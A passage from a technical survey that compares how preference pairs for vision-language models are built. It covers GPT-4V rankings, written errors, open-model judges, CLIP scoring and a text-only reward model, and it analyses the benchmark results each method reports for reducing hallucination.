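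Li, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat, a 7B model, on the pairs and called the result Silkie. They also tried simpler uses of the same answers. The table shows the 2024 results. MME consists of yes/no questions, with separate scores for perception and for cognition (arithmetic, translation, code and common sense). MathVista tests mathematics with images, and MMMU has college-level questions.

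| Training of Qwen-VL-Chat | MME perception | MME cognition | MMHal-Bench | MM-Vet | MathVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1439.1 | 362.5 | 2.89 | 45.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| DPO on GPT-4V's scores (Silkie) | 1539.6 | 397.1 | 3.02 | 49.9 | 42.5 | 37.4 |
| SFT on GPT-4V's answers | 1582.5 | 333.6 | 3.30 | 50.7 | 38.9 | 34.3 |
| DPO, GPT-4V's answer always chosen | 1210.0 | 248.6 | 2.76 | 45.9 | 37.7 | 32.8 |
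| DPO, longest answer always chosen | 1333.5 | 343.6 | 2.73 | 46.8 | 37.4 | 34.2 |

Silkie beat its base model on all six tests, but training the base model to imitate GPT-4V, without preferences, did better than Silkie on three of them. One was MMHal-Bench, the only hallucination test, where imitation raised the score by 0.41 and Silkie's DPO training raised it by 0.13. The benchmark's GPT-4 judge may give higher scores to answers that resemble GPT-4V's. Even so, Silkie's improvement in hallucination is not good evidence for the value of the preferences. The evidence is better for reasoning, because imitation lowered the scores on MME cognition, MathVista and MMMU, while DPO raised all three.

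The two simpler DPO rules show that rejected answers do not always help. When GPT-4V's answer was always the chosen one, the model began to give detailed answers to MME's yes-or-no questions, which explains much of the fall. Its margin between chosen and rejected answers kept growing during training, as one would expect if it had learned to recognise GPT-4V's writing. The size of the damage is uncertain, however, because the same rule slightly raised the MME perception score in the 2023 paper, from 1440.5 to 1460.9.

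GPT-4V wrote relatively few of the answers in Silkie's training data. If the team sampled the 12 models evenly, GPT-4V answered a third of the instructions and appears in about a sixth of the possible pairs. Most of the other chosen answers came from models that scored about the same as Qwen-VL-Chat or worse. I expect copying to matter less in those pairs, though Silkie could still learn particular strengths of other models from them. A cleaner test would keep GPT-4V's scores but remove its answers from the pool.

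### More pairs, or clearer ones

Li, Xie and colleagues also trained on different fractions of VLFeedback. Performance hardly changed until they used more than a fifth of the set, or about 80,000 pairs. With a fifth, the model scored 45.1 on MM-Vet, slightly below its 45.7 before this training. As they added the rest of the set, the score rose to 49.9 with no sign of levelling off.

Yet the same paper reports that training on only 1,400 pairs improved MME perception and MM-Vet scores. To match the size of RLHF-V, the team sampled 1,400 instructions and paired the highest-ranked answer to each with the lowest-ranked one. This probably worked because the answers in these pairs differed much more clearly than those in the full set, which left out only exact ties. Training length may also have contributed. The 2023 version used 1,000 steps for this experiment, which is about 180 passes over the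 data if the batch size stayed at 256. The supposed minimum of 80,000 pairs therefore applies at most to unfiltered VLFeedback with this training procedure.

With datasets of equal size, neither kind of label was better overall. Training on RLHF-V's human corrections improved the MMHal-Bench score but lowered the MME cognition and MM-Vet scores. Training on GPT-4V's rankings left MMHal-Bench and MME cognition scores roughly unchanged. The team concludes that AI labels give more comprehensive improvements, which is fair for general ability but not for hallucination.

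The gains also depend on the base model. VLFeedback raised LLaVA-Next's MM-Vet score from 38.2 to 44.1 for the version built on the Vicuna language model, but only from 43.8 to 44.2 for the version built on Mistral. Both versions improved by about 0.3 on MMHal-Bench.

### POVID: GPT-4V writes the errors

In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) developed POVID to avoid preference pairs in which both answers are wrong about the image. They took 17,000 examples from LLaVA's SFT data, used the existing answers as the chosen ones and had GPT-4V write the rejected ones.

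For captions, GPT-4V is prompted to keep the main meaning but make the answer wrong, for example by adding objects that often occur in such scenes, changing numbers or relationships, or altering attributes such as colour. For reasoning questions, GPT-4V puts errors into the reasoning and changes the result if the errors affect it.

One example shows two men in a small boat with a television. In the chosen answer, one man stands and watches the television while the other rows. The rejected answer adds fishing poles and describes the standing man as seated and both men as watching the television. The fishing poles are a well-chosen error because a VLM that relies on what usually appears with boats might hallucinate them too.

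POVID's chosen answers come from LLaVA's SFT data and carry over any errors in it. LLaVA-1.5 had already trained on that data, so the chosen answers offered little new to copy. GPT-4V supplied text only for the rejected answers, which DPO trains the model to avoid. Copying better answers is therefore unlikely to explain much of any gain.

Zhou and colleagues compared their preference pairs with three other datasets by training LLaVA-1.5-7B on each with DPO. The full version of POVID adds a second training stage with noisy images.

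| Pairs used for DPO | CHAIR$_S$ (lower is better) | CHAIR$_I$ (lower is better) | POPE | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 12.7 | 85.90 | 2.42 | 63.4 |
| VLFeedback | 56.3 | 11.4 | 83.72 | 2.62 | 62.1 |
| LLaVA-RLHF, human rankings | 54.0 | 9.3 | 81.50 | 2.53 | 63.7 |
| RLHF-V, human corrections | 44.6 | 7.9 | 86.20 | 2.59 | 65.4 |
| POVID, written errors only | 39.6 | 6.3 | 86.04 | 2.65 | 67.5 |
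| POVID, full | 31.8 | 5.4 | 86.90 | 2.69 | 68.7 |

This comparison of human corrections with rankings is fairer than the original one between RLHF-V and LLaVA-RLHF because the base model is now the same. RLHF-V's 1,400 corrections beat LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 rankings on all five measures. On captions, they also beat VLFeedback, which is hundreds of times larger. POVID's written errors did better still and account for 27 of the 35 points by which it lowered CHAIR$_S$.

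These results favour constructed pairs over ranked ones, at least for reducing hallucination in captions. They do not show how many ranked pairs one constructed pair can replace, because the sets differ in images, questions and size (a later experiment compares sets of equal size). Zhou and colleagues also trained the models on the competing datasets themselves. They did not report how many real objects the captions still mentioned, so shorter or more cautious captions could explain part of the gain. The differences on MMHal-Bench are too small to rank the trained models.

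CHAIR results also vary between papers. For VLFeedback on the same base model, *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists a CHAIR$_S$ of 40.3 instead of 56.3. When Li, Xie and colleagues tested the released POVID model, it scored 1423.9 on MME perception, down from 1510.7 for LLaVA-1.5.

### HA-DPO: GPT-4 corrects the errors

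In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a method called HA-DPO. They had a VLM describe 2,000 images from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people wrote short descriptions of many regions of each image. GPT-4 then checked each sentence of the VLM's description against these human annotations, without seeing the image, and rewrote the sentences it judged hallucinated.

In one example, the VLM describes one skier at the top of a slope while the others ski down. GPT-4 replaces that sentence with one about a woman smiling at the camera, which fits an annotation that the people are posing. But it also rejects a sentence about a snow-covered slope with trees because no annotation mentions them, then contradicts itself about the snow by putting four skiers on a snowy hill in the replacement. GPT-4 treated details missing from the annotations as if they were missing from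 the image.

Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite both answers three times so that the VLM would learn accuracy rather than GPT-4's style. This gave 6,000 pairs of chosen and rejected descriptions, and about 10,000 preference pairs in question-and-answer form brought the total to roughly 16,000. Because GPT-4 wrote both sides, the VLM gains little by imitating its wording, though length can still differ (in the skiing example, the first chosen version has 38 words and the first rejected one 83). The correct details come from Visual Genome's human annotators, so the labels depend on human annotation as much as on GPT-4.

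Zhao and colleagues measured GPT-4's accuracy as a sentence checker on about 250 sentences. It was right 88.3% of the time with Visual Genome's annotations alone and 95.8% when people added further facts about the test images. The training set did not have these added facts. At 88.3% accuracy per sentence, and with independent errors, GPT-4 would judge every sentence correctly in fewer than half of six-sentence descriptions.

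The headline result is a rise in POPE accuracy on the random split from 51.1% to 86.1% for MiniGPT-4, an early open VLM. Before training, MiniGPT-4 answered "yes" to 98.7% of these questions, so it could not have scored much above 50%. Most of the gain comes from correcting this bias. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which did not have this bias, rose from 89.6% to 90.5%.

The effect was smaller in free descriptions. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 judge descriptions of 200 images, and the share of sentences with a hallucination fell from 47.3% to 44.4% for MiniGPT-4 and from 36.7% to 34.0% for LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-1.5's MME cognition score also fell, from 355.7 to 313.9. However, Li, Xie and colleagues report a score of only 316.1 for LLaVA-1.5 before preference training, which would make the loss negligible.

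### A small set annotated by Gemini

Training on questions about images can weaken a VLM's handling of text, because these questions are less varied and complex than the instructions its language model learned from. Li, Lin and Pei (2024), in *Multi-modal Preference Alignment Remedies Degradation of Visual Instruction Tuning on Language Models*, tried to repair this with a small preference set. They used Gemini, Google's proprietary model, to rate answers on five quality metrics for about 5,000 visual questions (6,000 in the paper's first version).

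Li, Lin and Pei used the set to compare several training methods, including SFT, rejection sampling and DPO. Rejection sampling normally means generating several answers and training only on the best, so the model learns by imitation, as in SFT. Comparing both with DPO on the same annotations is a good way to separate the effect of preference learning from that of imitation.

They concluded that preference alignment restores the ability the language model lost during visual training. A few thousand examples may be enough for this because the model had the ability before. Reducing hallucination could take more, since the model has to learn to rely on the image instead of on likely guesses, so we can't infer much from this result about how many pairs that would require.

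### Replacements for GPT-4V in 2025 and 2026

No single labeller seems to have replaced GPT-4V, although a few papers are too small a sample to show how common each alternative is. In March 2025, *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs* still described labelling by people and by commercial models such as GPT-4V as the common strategies. Its own method builds preference pairs automatically from existing instruction data.

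Later work used more specialised judges or avoided ranking answers. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) trains a classifier to estimate how likely an answer is to contain a hallucination, then uses it to select the chosen and rejected answers from several samples. *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (2026) generates the answers for its training data with the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The rejected answers in its 10,000 preference pairs come from removing some of the instruction's requirements or editing the image. *VisualDeltas* (2026) builds pairs from differences in image quality and has versions with and without labels.

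## Labels from open models and automatic scorers: RLAIF-V, CLIP-DPO and SynthAlign

GPT-4V was useful as a labeller because it was more capable than the VLMs trained on its labels. Developers whose own model is already among the best have no stronger model to label their data. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) expected this to become more common, and they tried to train a VLM using an open judge of similar ability.

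In 2024, open VLMs were bad at rating whole answers. RLAIF-V therefore asks the VLM easier questions. CLIP-DPO replaces the VLM with a scorer that measures how well a caption matches an image, and SynthAlign uses a reward model that takes the answers as input, but not the image.

### RLAIF-V: judging one claim at a time

The VLM being trained first answers the same question several times, with only the random seed changed each time. The answers are similar in style, so they differ mostly in what they claim about the image.

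A language model then splits each answer into single factual claims, leaves out opinions, and turns every claim into a yes/no question. A statement that the clock reads around 11:20 becomes the question of whether it does. An open VLM looks at the image and gives a probability for "yes" and for "no". If an answer $y$ has $m$ claims $c_1,\dots,c_m$, its score is minus the number of claims for which "no" is more likely:

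$$S(y)=-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[p_{\text{no}}(c_j)>p_{\text{yes}}(c_j)\big]$$

Any two answers with different scores can form a preference pair. Yu and colleagues keep at most two randomly chosen pairs per question, which they say reduces performance only slightly.

RLAIF-V trains in four rounds with 4,000 questions each, for a total of 16,000 questions and at most 32,000 pairs. In every round, the latest version of the model writes new answers, the judge scores them, and DPO runs on the resulting pairs. A 12B model trained without refreshing the answers soon stopped improving, while the version with new answers each round kept getting better.

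Collecting the data for a 7B model took 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and training took 6 hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the data cost about $770 and the training about $100. The data cost about 5 cents per question, including sampling the answers, compared with about 0.4 cents for GPT-4V's ratings in VLFeedback.

### The trained model hallucinates less than its judge

The main experiment trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with LLaVA-NeXT-34B as the judge. In another experiment, the open 12B model OmniLMM judged its own answers. The human check in the table covers 146 answers.

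| Model | Object HalBench, captions with a hallucinated object | Human check, answers with a hallucination | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | AMBER F1 | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.6% | 65.1% | 51.0% | 77.7 | 59.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B after RLAIF-V | 8.5% | 37.7% | 29.2% | 84.5 | 64.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B (its judge) | 12.6% | 53.4% | 34.4% | 85.4 | 77.7 |
| OmniLMM-12B | 12.2% | 50.7% | 36.5% | 89.5 | 72.7 |
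| OmniLMM-12B after RLAIF-V (its own judge) | 3.3% | 29.5% | 29.2% | 90.9 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4V | 13.6% | 45.9% | 28.1% | 87.4 | 93.1 |

RLAIF-V's 7B model hallucinated less after training than the 34B model that judged it. Copying the judge's answers cannot explain this, because the judge wrote none of them and only supplied yes/no probabilities. RLAIF-V is therefore much better evidence for preference learning than Silkie, where GPT-4V wrote some of the chosen answers.

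RLAIF-V reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's errors without making the model much less informative. *Synth-Align* (Wijaya, Nguyen and Cheung, 2024) reports that on AMBER, the share of false objects in the model's descriptions fell from 7.7% to 3.0% after RLAIF-V, while coverage of the real objects fell only from 51.6% to 50.4%. Its LLaVA-Bench score also rose. Without these results, brevity could have explained the improvement, because counting errors favours shorter answers. An answer with one error in four claims beats an answer with two errors in twelve.

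The phrase "Super GPT-4V Trustworthiness" in the paper's title is fair for most of these hallucination tests, but not for MMHal-Bench. GPT-4V remained far more helpful on LLaVA-Bench.

### What splitting the answers contributes

To test the splitting step, Yu and colleagues had three judges label answers for LLaVA-1.5-7B both claim by claim and with one overall rating per answer.

| Judge | Object HalBench, whole answer | Object HalBench, by claim | AMBER F1, whole answer | AMBER F1, by claim |
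|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 53.6% | 53.6% | 77.7 | 77.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.4% | 39.5% | 48.3 | 81.3 |
| OmniLMM-12B | 46.7% | 33.0% | 53.2 | 78.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 58.4% | 20.6% | 78.5 | 86.0 |

When the judges rated whole answers, training on the largest judge's ratings made the model's captions worse than before training, and training on either smaller judge's ratings made its answers to yes/no questions much worse. When the judges rated each claim separately, training on any judge's ratings improved both captions and yes/no answers, and the largest judge's ratings improved them most.

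LLaVA-1.5-7B judged itself in the first of these runs, and its hallucination rate still fell by 14 points. A model can presumably recognise some of its own writing mistakes because, when asked separately about one object, it isn't influenced by the text it has already written. Self-judging is close to training without labels, since the only outside help is a text model that splits the answers. But it cannot fix an error that the model makes both when writing and when judging. The 34B judge lowered the rate by another 19 points, which gives an idea of how much a better judge helps.

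### Did RLAIF-V beat human labels?

On the questions from the RLHF-V dataset, LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated in 28.5% of captions after training on the human corrections. After training on its own answers, labelled by the 34B judge, it hallucinated in 10.1%. This does not show that the machine labels were better, because the answers used for training also differed.

LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote none of the answers that people corrected in that dataset. About two thirds came from two older VLMs, Muffin and the first LLaVA. The human-corrected pairs therefore taught LLaVA-1.5-7B to avoid other models' mistakes.

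A further run suggests that the source of the answers mattered more than the accuracy of the labels. Yu and colleagues kept the RLAIF-V pairs but replaced each chosen answer with the human-corrected one. This made the chosen answers more accurate, but the hallucination rate rose from 10.1% to 25.7%. They suspect that the model learned superficial patterns in the human text instead of accuracy. As with MM-RLHF, a fair test of human labels would need people to rank the model's own answers.

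Preference pairs made for one model can still help others. The first round of pairs made for OmniLMM reduced hallucination in four other VLMs, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM itself, which had less room to improve.

### CLIP-DPO: 750,000 pairs from a similarity score

CLIP is a model trained on captioned images to give matching images and text a high similarity score. It doesn't generate text, but it can score millions of captions with little compute. *CLIP-DPO* (Ouali, Bulat and colleagues, 2024) used it to rank captions.

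CLIP-DPO first tested whether CLIP could detect errors that a VLM misses. GPT-4 inserted three kinds of errors into 1,000 good captions, and the test kept only the cases where LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the false caption a higher probability than the true one. That left 61 captions with an invented object, 76 with a wrong attribute and 119 with a wrong relation. CLIP scored the true caption higher in 83% of the cases with invented objects and in at least 59% for every kind of error. The lower figure is not much better than guessing, although the cases were chosen because LLaVA got them wrong. The test leaves out captions that LLaVA already ranked correctly, where wrong labels from CLIP could do harm.

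To build the training set, three small VLMs from the MobileVLM-v2 family captioned images from their own SFT data, using five prompts each. A text model also wrote two questions per image, each with a right and a wrong answer based on the captions. Several filters then reduced the material:

- They removed some of the images of text, which get unusually high CLIP scores.
- They dropped captions with a score below about 28, questions below about 25, and long captions, because CLIP learned mainly from short ones.
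- The two captions in a pair had to be similar in length and differ by more than about 2 points. Only the pair with the widest gap stayed for each image.

About 700,000 caption pairs and 50,000 question pairs remained. In one published example, the chosen caption mentions an Apple computer and a laptop on a desk, and the rejected one mentions a laptop and a desktop computer. CLIP scored the more specific caption higher, so DPO treats the other as worse, even though both could accurately describe the same photograph.

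CLIP-DPO cut the share of false objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER descriptions from 7.8% to 3.7%, and the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 36.4% to 16.6%. Coverage dropped from 51.0% to 47.8%. RLAIF-V got a slightly better result on the same base model with a small fraction of the pairs, so the size of CLIP-DPO's set is weak evidence of how many pairs the task requires. Ouali and colleagues did not test smaller subsets.

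The MobileVLM models hardly improved on descriptions. For the 1.7B version, the share of descriptions with a hallucination rose from 8.9% to 10.8%. Its overall AMBER score still rose from 81.4 to 85.3, because that score averages the description results with the F1 on yes/no questions, which rose by 8 points.

That pattern makes LLaVA's gain harder to interpret. MobileVLM, which generated the captions, already hallucinated much less than LLaVA before DPO. LLaVA may have learned MobileVLM's shorter, more cautious style as well as CLIP's preferences. SFT on the chosen captions would have separated these effects, but the ablations only vary the loss and the CLIP model.

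LLaVA's scores fell on other benchmarks, from 62.0 to 59.3 on GQA, a test of reasoning about images, and from 58.2 to 56.4 on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images. The 1.7B MobileVLM lost more than 4 points on TextVQA. The filters had removed many images containing text, which may explain the lower TextVQA scores.

### SynthAlign: a judge that cannot see the image

SynthAlign uses about 9,000 pairs on artificial images. GPT-4 writes a description of a scene, Stable Diffusion turns it into four images, and ImageReward, a model trained on human ratings of generated images, picks the best. GPT-4o then writes a question about the scene. Several open VLMs, including versions of LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL2.5, answer it. ArmoRM, a reward model built on the text model Llama 3 8B, scores the answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The highest-scoring answer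 is paired as the chosen response with the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

ArmoRM can score correctness only from the text. One published question asks what passengers see as a train crosses a river with skyscrapers in the distance. ArmoRM can check whether an answer fits that description, but not whether the image shows skyscrapers. The rejected answer is longer and speculates about boats, parks and riverbanks. Training a VLM to prefer the shorter answer could teach it to stop guessing without giving it any information about what is in the image.

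LLaVA-1.5-7B's MMHal-Bench score reportedly rose from 2.36 to 3.49, equal to GPT-4V's, and its hallucination rate fell from 51% to 25%. With 96 questions, chance alone is unlikely to explain that difference.

However, the scores may not be directly comparable. The baseline figures match those in RLAIF-V, where text-only GPT-4 graded the answers, while Wijaya and colleagues describe GPT-4V as the grader. Amirloo and colleagues found that changing the judge on this benchmark can change which model looks better. One row in Wijaya and colleagues' results also lists Silkie's scores as those of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on Silkie's data, although Silkie is a version of Qwen-VL-Chat.

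Improvements were much smaller on other benchmarks. On AMBER, the share of false objects fell only from 7.7% to 7.5%. POPE accuracy rose from 86.1% to 87.6%, and precision from 89.1% to 97.8%. Since half of POPE's questions concern objects that are present, these figures imply that recall fell from about 82% to 77% and that the model answered "yes" to 39% of questions instead of 46%. One would expect training against speculation to make the model answer "yes" less often.

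Wijaya and colleagues also varied the number of pairs.

| Pairs | Object HalBench, CHAIR$_S$ | Object HalBench, CHAIR$_I$ | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.8 | 12.7 | 85.9 |
| 2,000 | 47.3 | 35.9 | 82.1 |
| 5,000 | 43.7 | 28.0 | 84.8 |
| 7,000 | 42.4 | 26.7 | 87.5 |
| 9,000 | 40.7 | 24.8 | 87.6 |
| 12,000 | 39.0 | 23.6 | 88.1 |

From 2,000 pairs on, more data improved all three measures, though the last 3,000 pairs added little. The change from 0 to 2,000 pairs is suspicious, because fewer captions contained a hallucinated object, yet the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated almost tripled. Training could only have caused this if captions named far fewer objects or hallucinations were concentrated in fewer captions. It is more likely that the untrained model was tested in a different setup, since its CHAIR figures are identical to those Zhou and colleagues published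 for POVID. It is therefore safer to compare the trained models with each other than with the baseline.

### What SynthAlign's gain can be credited to

ArmoRM's preferences may have helped, but the VLMs that wrote the answers were often stronger than LLaVA-1.5-7B, so part of the gain could come from imitating them.

LLaVA-1.6-7B is closer in ability to the models that wrote the answers, and it gained almost nothing, which fits this explanation. With 9,000 pairs, CHAIR$_S$ rose from 11.7 to 14.0 and POPE accuracy fell from 86.5% to 84.9%. With 12,000 pairs, CHAIR$_S$ was 10.0 and POPE accuracy was 86.6%. If ArmoRM's labels carried much information about hallucination in general, the stronger model should have benefited more consistently. But it also had fewer errors to fix, so this evidence is only suggestive.

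The ablations cover only the images and the size of the set. Wijaya and colleagues compared the images chosen by ImageReward and CLIP, for instance, and GPT-4o preferred ImageReward's 53 times and CLIP's 37 times, with 10 ties. None of the experiments replaces ArmoRM with a random choice or a judge that sees the image, and none trains the model by SFT on the chosen answers. The gain can therefore be attributed only to the whole pipeline, including the stronger VLMs and the new images, and doesn't show that a text-only judge can detect visual errors.

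### How accurate a judge has to be

RLAIF-V offers the most direct evidence, because it compared two scoring rules and measured both the labels and the trained models. Scoring answers by the number of rejected claims gave preference pairs that agreed with people 96.7% of the time, and the trained model hallucinated in 13.3% of Object HalBench captions. Scoring by the share of claims rejected gave 83.3% agreement and a hallucination rate of 27.1%. The rate before this training was 53.6%, so the less accurate labels cut it by about half and the more accurate ones by about three-quarters. Some of that difference may come from the rules themselves, since scoring by share rewards long answers full of safe claims. The agreement rates also correspond to 29 and 25 matches out of 30, so the sample may have been small.

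A judge can be wrong about single claims fairly often and still produce accurately labelled pairs. Suppose two answers differ in one claim, which is true in one and false in the other, and the judge is right about 85% of claims, with independent errors. It ranks the answers correctly when it judges both claims correctly, which happens 72% of the time, and reverses them when it misjudges both, which happens 2% of the time. In the other 26% of cases the answers tie, and the pair drops out. About 97% of the remaining pairs have the right label.

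The calculation is optimistic because it assumes a real difference between the answers. If both claims are true, the same judge rejects exactly one of them 26% of the time, which creates a false preference. The calculation also leaves out systematic errors.

Below some level of quality, a scorer seems to do harm. Ouali and colleagues repeated CLIP-DPO on the 1.7B MobileVLM with four different scorers. Three raised the AMBER score from 81.4 to between 84.3 and 85.3, but the smaller, original CLIP model lowered it to 79.8 despite their filters.

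### Open judges in 2026

Newer open reward models are better than chance, but their accuracy varies with the type of question. On VL-RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers, *Learning What Matters* lists Skywork-VL-Reward at 79.8% accuracy on hallucination and 60.9% on reasoning. IXC-2.5-Reward does better on general questions (80.1%) and worse on hallucination (65.3%). A judge's average score therefore doesn't reliably show whether it suits a particular set of pairs.

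In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave an open judge, Qwen3-VL-30B, a checklist for each question, with a reference answer and a weight for every item. The judge, which had no extra training, scored each item three times as no, partial or full credit, and the median score was used. The checklists raised its average accuracy across five judging benchmarks from 71.7% to 74.8%, about the same as GPT-5.4's 74.9%. Asking it to reason step by step without a checklist lowered its accuracy to 69.2%.

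They then trained the same VLM on pairs made from its own answers. The chosen answer had to meet nearly all the essential checklist items, the rejected answer had to clearly fail at least one or partly fail two, and their total scores had to differ by a set margin. The average on three tests of diagrams, charts and reasoning rose from 81.1 to 82.7, whereas pairs based only on the outcome lowered it to 75.8. A judge that is right three quarters of the time on a benchmark can evidently produce useful pairs if the filter discards close calls. Frontier models wrote the checklists, partly from human annotations, so the labels do not come purely from open models.

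Judging many candidates takes time, as RLAIF-V shows. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) presents a 4B reward model that scores all the answers to a question in a single pass. Training it took 436,000 preference samples, so a developer who uses such a judge needs fewer new labels but still depends on the many used to train it.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trains a small scoring layer on top of a frozen model without human labels. The layer learned more from the paper's automatically mined pairs than from the same number of RLAIF-V pairs. In a further step, automatic checks label several of the VLM's answers. One round of DPO on pairs of these answers lowered the VLM's CHAIR score by 3 to 6 points without hurting its question answering.

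## Human, ranked and corrupted pairs compared at 5,000 examples

Most of the comparisons so far changed the base model, the questions or the number of pairs along with the labels. In a 2024 Apple study, Amirloo and colleagues trained the same base model, LLaVA 1.6-7B (a stronger successor to LLaVA-1.5-7B), with ordinary DPO on three published datasets: VLFeedback's GPT-4V rankings, POVID's corrupted answers and RLHF-V's human corrections. They trained on each full dataset and on a random sample of 5,000 examples from it. For RLHF-V, they used an enlarged release with about 5,700 corrections instead of the original 1,400.

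### Three sets, whole and cut down

In the table, the MMHal-Bench judge sees the image, and recall counts the COCO objects that captions mention.

| Pairs used for DPO | POPE | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 43.94 | 68.13 |
| VLFeedback, 80,000 | 81.84 | 2.99 | 90.55 | 43.85 | 66.67 |
| VLFeedback, 5,000 | 86.31 | 3.00 | 83.10 | 43.21 | 68.03 |
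| POVID, 17,000 | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.05 | 40.60 | 73.48 |
| POVID, 5,000 | 88.18 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 43.39 | 71.80 |
| RLHF-V, 5,700 | 83.86 | 3.26 | 70.58 | 37.16 | 64.26 |
| RLHF-V, 5,000 | 84.39 | 3.35 | 72.09 | 39.72 | 64.68 |

Cutting VLFeedback to a sixteenth of its size did not change the MMHal-Bench score. It removed most of the gain on LLaVA-Bench, where the full set had lifted the 7B model above the 13B and 34B versions without preference training, which scored 86.10 and 88.35. The POPE score no longer fell, as it had with the full set. With VLFeedback, a few thousand examples were enough for the full reduction in hallucination, but helpfulness kept improving with more.

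Training on more examples also meant more updates, though. Amirloo and colleagues made three to seven passes over each set in batches of 16 to 48, which gives about 300 to 2,200 updates for 5,000 examples and 5,000 to 35,000 for 80,000. The extra helpfulness could come from the new examples or from the extra updates.

Training on RLHF-V gave the best MMHal-Bench score at 5,000 examples but made the model much less helpful, lowering its score by almost 9 points on LLaVA-Bench and 4 on MM-Vet. The model's captions also mentioned fewer of the objects in the image, so some of the improvement in hallucination may come from describing less. On LLaVA-1.5, however, Zhou and colleagues found that RLHF-V raised the LLaVA-Bench score by 2 points. The answers that people corrected for RLHF-V came largely from VLMs older than LLaVA 1.6, so even the corrected versions may be worse than a stronger model's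 own answers.

POVID had the opposite effect on captions, raising recall by almost 4 points with 5,000 examples and by more than 5 with the full set. Zhou and colleagues had reported a large drop in caption hallucination but left open whether the captions were just describing less of each image. The higher recall shows that, on this model at least, they described more. The rise of 1.8 points on POPE is harder to interpret because Neuhaus and Hein found that many of the benchmark's labels were wrong.

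None of the sets improved the MM-Vet score, and the larger versions of POVID and RLHF-V lowered it more than the smaller ones. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that the pairs lack the specialised knowledge that MM-Vet requires. If so, a smaller set does less harm mainly because it changes the model less.

### How much the scores vary by chance

Two of the study's results happen to indicate how precise its scores are. The untrained model has a LLaVA-Bench score of 80.85 in most of the tables but 78.96 in the one on online DPO, a difference of 1.9 points. Removing 700 corrections, an eighth of the RLHF-V examples, raised MM-Vet by 2.6 points and MMHal-Bench by 0.09. Differences of this size probably come from the random sample, the training settings and the judge, and the removed corrections are unlikely to have been especially harmful.

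The tests are small enough for that. LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild has only 60 questions and MM-Vet 218.

Amirloo and colleagues varied the training settings and reported only the best result for each method. A full grid of the settings they varied would have 432 combinations. Reporting the best result is fairer than using one arbitrary setting for every method, but it favours lucky runs. If 20 runs are equally good and differ only by random noise, the best one scores on average almost two standard deviations above the mean.

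The choice of loss matters about as much as the choice of dataset. Amirloo and colleagues also trained on the full POVID set with IPO, a relative of DPO that trains towards a fixed margin instead of rewarding ever larger ones. The model scored 82.34 on LLaVA-Bench and 43.99 on MM-Vet with IPO, compared with 78.63 and 40.60 with DPO. Much of the apparent harm from training on the full set therefore came from how DPO used the pairs.

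I would trust the large effects in the table, such as RLHF-V's drop on LLaVA-Bench and the gain from the full VLFeedback dataset. A two-point gap between datasets is too small to rank them.

### Changing one part of the pair

The three sets still differ in their questions, chosen answers and rejected answers. To vary these separately, Amirloo and colleagues built new sets of 5,000 pairs from VLFeedback. The chosen answers were ones that GPT-4V had ranked highly, and GPT-4 corrupted each one to make the rejected answer.

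GPT-4 received the question and answer, with instructions to add a mistake that nobody could recognise from the text alone. One worked example in its prompt replaces the title of a quilting book with that of an invented embroidery book. In another, a driving assistant's original answer recommends driving on because the light is green, and the corrupted answer recommends stopping because the light on the driver's side is red.

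| 5,000 pairs for DPO | POPE | MMHal-Bench, text-only judge | MMHal-Bench, judge with image | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.40 | 2.95 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 43.94 |
| VLFeedback as published (ranked) | 86.31 | 2.92 | 3.00 | 83.10 | 43.21 |
| Corrupted rejections, varied questions | 85.59 | 3.39 | 3.33 | 86.65 | 37.98 |
| Corrupted, questions from SFT | 87.63 | 2.85 | 2.96 | 86.55 | 41.47 |
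| Corrupted, questions from SFT, GPT-4V's answers chosen | 86.78 | 3.30 | 3.02 | 86.77 | 40.14 |
| Corrupted, questions from SFT, LLaVA-1.5's answers chosen | 87.52 | 3.03 | 3.01 | 88.64 | 42.16 |

Replacing the ranked rejections with one set of corrupted ones raised MMHal-Bench from 3.00 to 3.33 but cut MM-Vet by 5 points. Amirloo and colleagues conclude that subtle differences between the two answers can greatly reduce hallucination, even with little data. Their other three corrupted sets don't support this, because they score between 2.96 and 3.02 on MMHal-Bench with the image-aware judge, about the same as the ranked pairs. All four corrupted sets beat the ranked pairs by at least 3 points on LLaVA-Bench but did worse on MM-Vet.

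Questions the model had already seen during SFT worked about as well as new ones. Scores hardly changed on LLaVA-Bench, were lower on MMHal-Bench, and were higher on POPE and MM-Vet. A developer can therefore cut costs by reusing the images and questions from SFT instead of collecting new ones.

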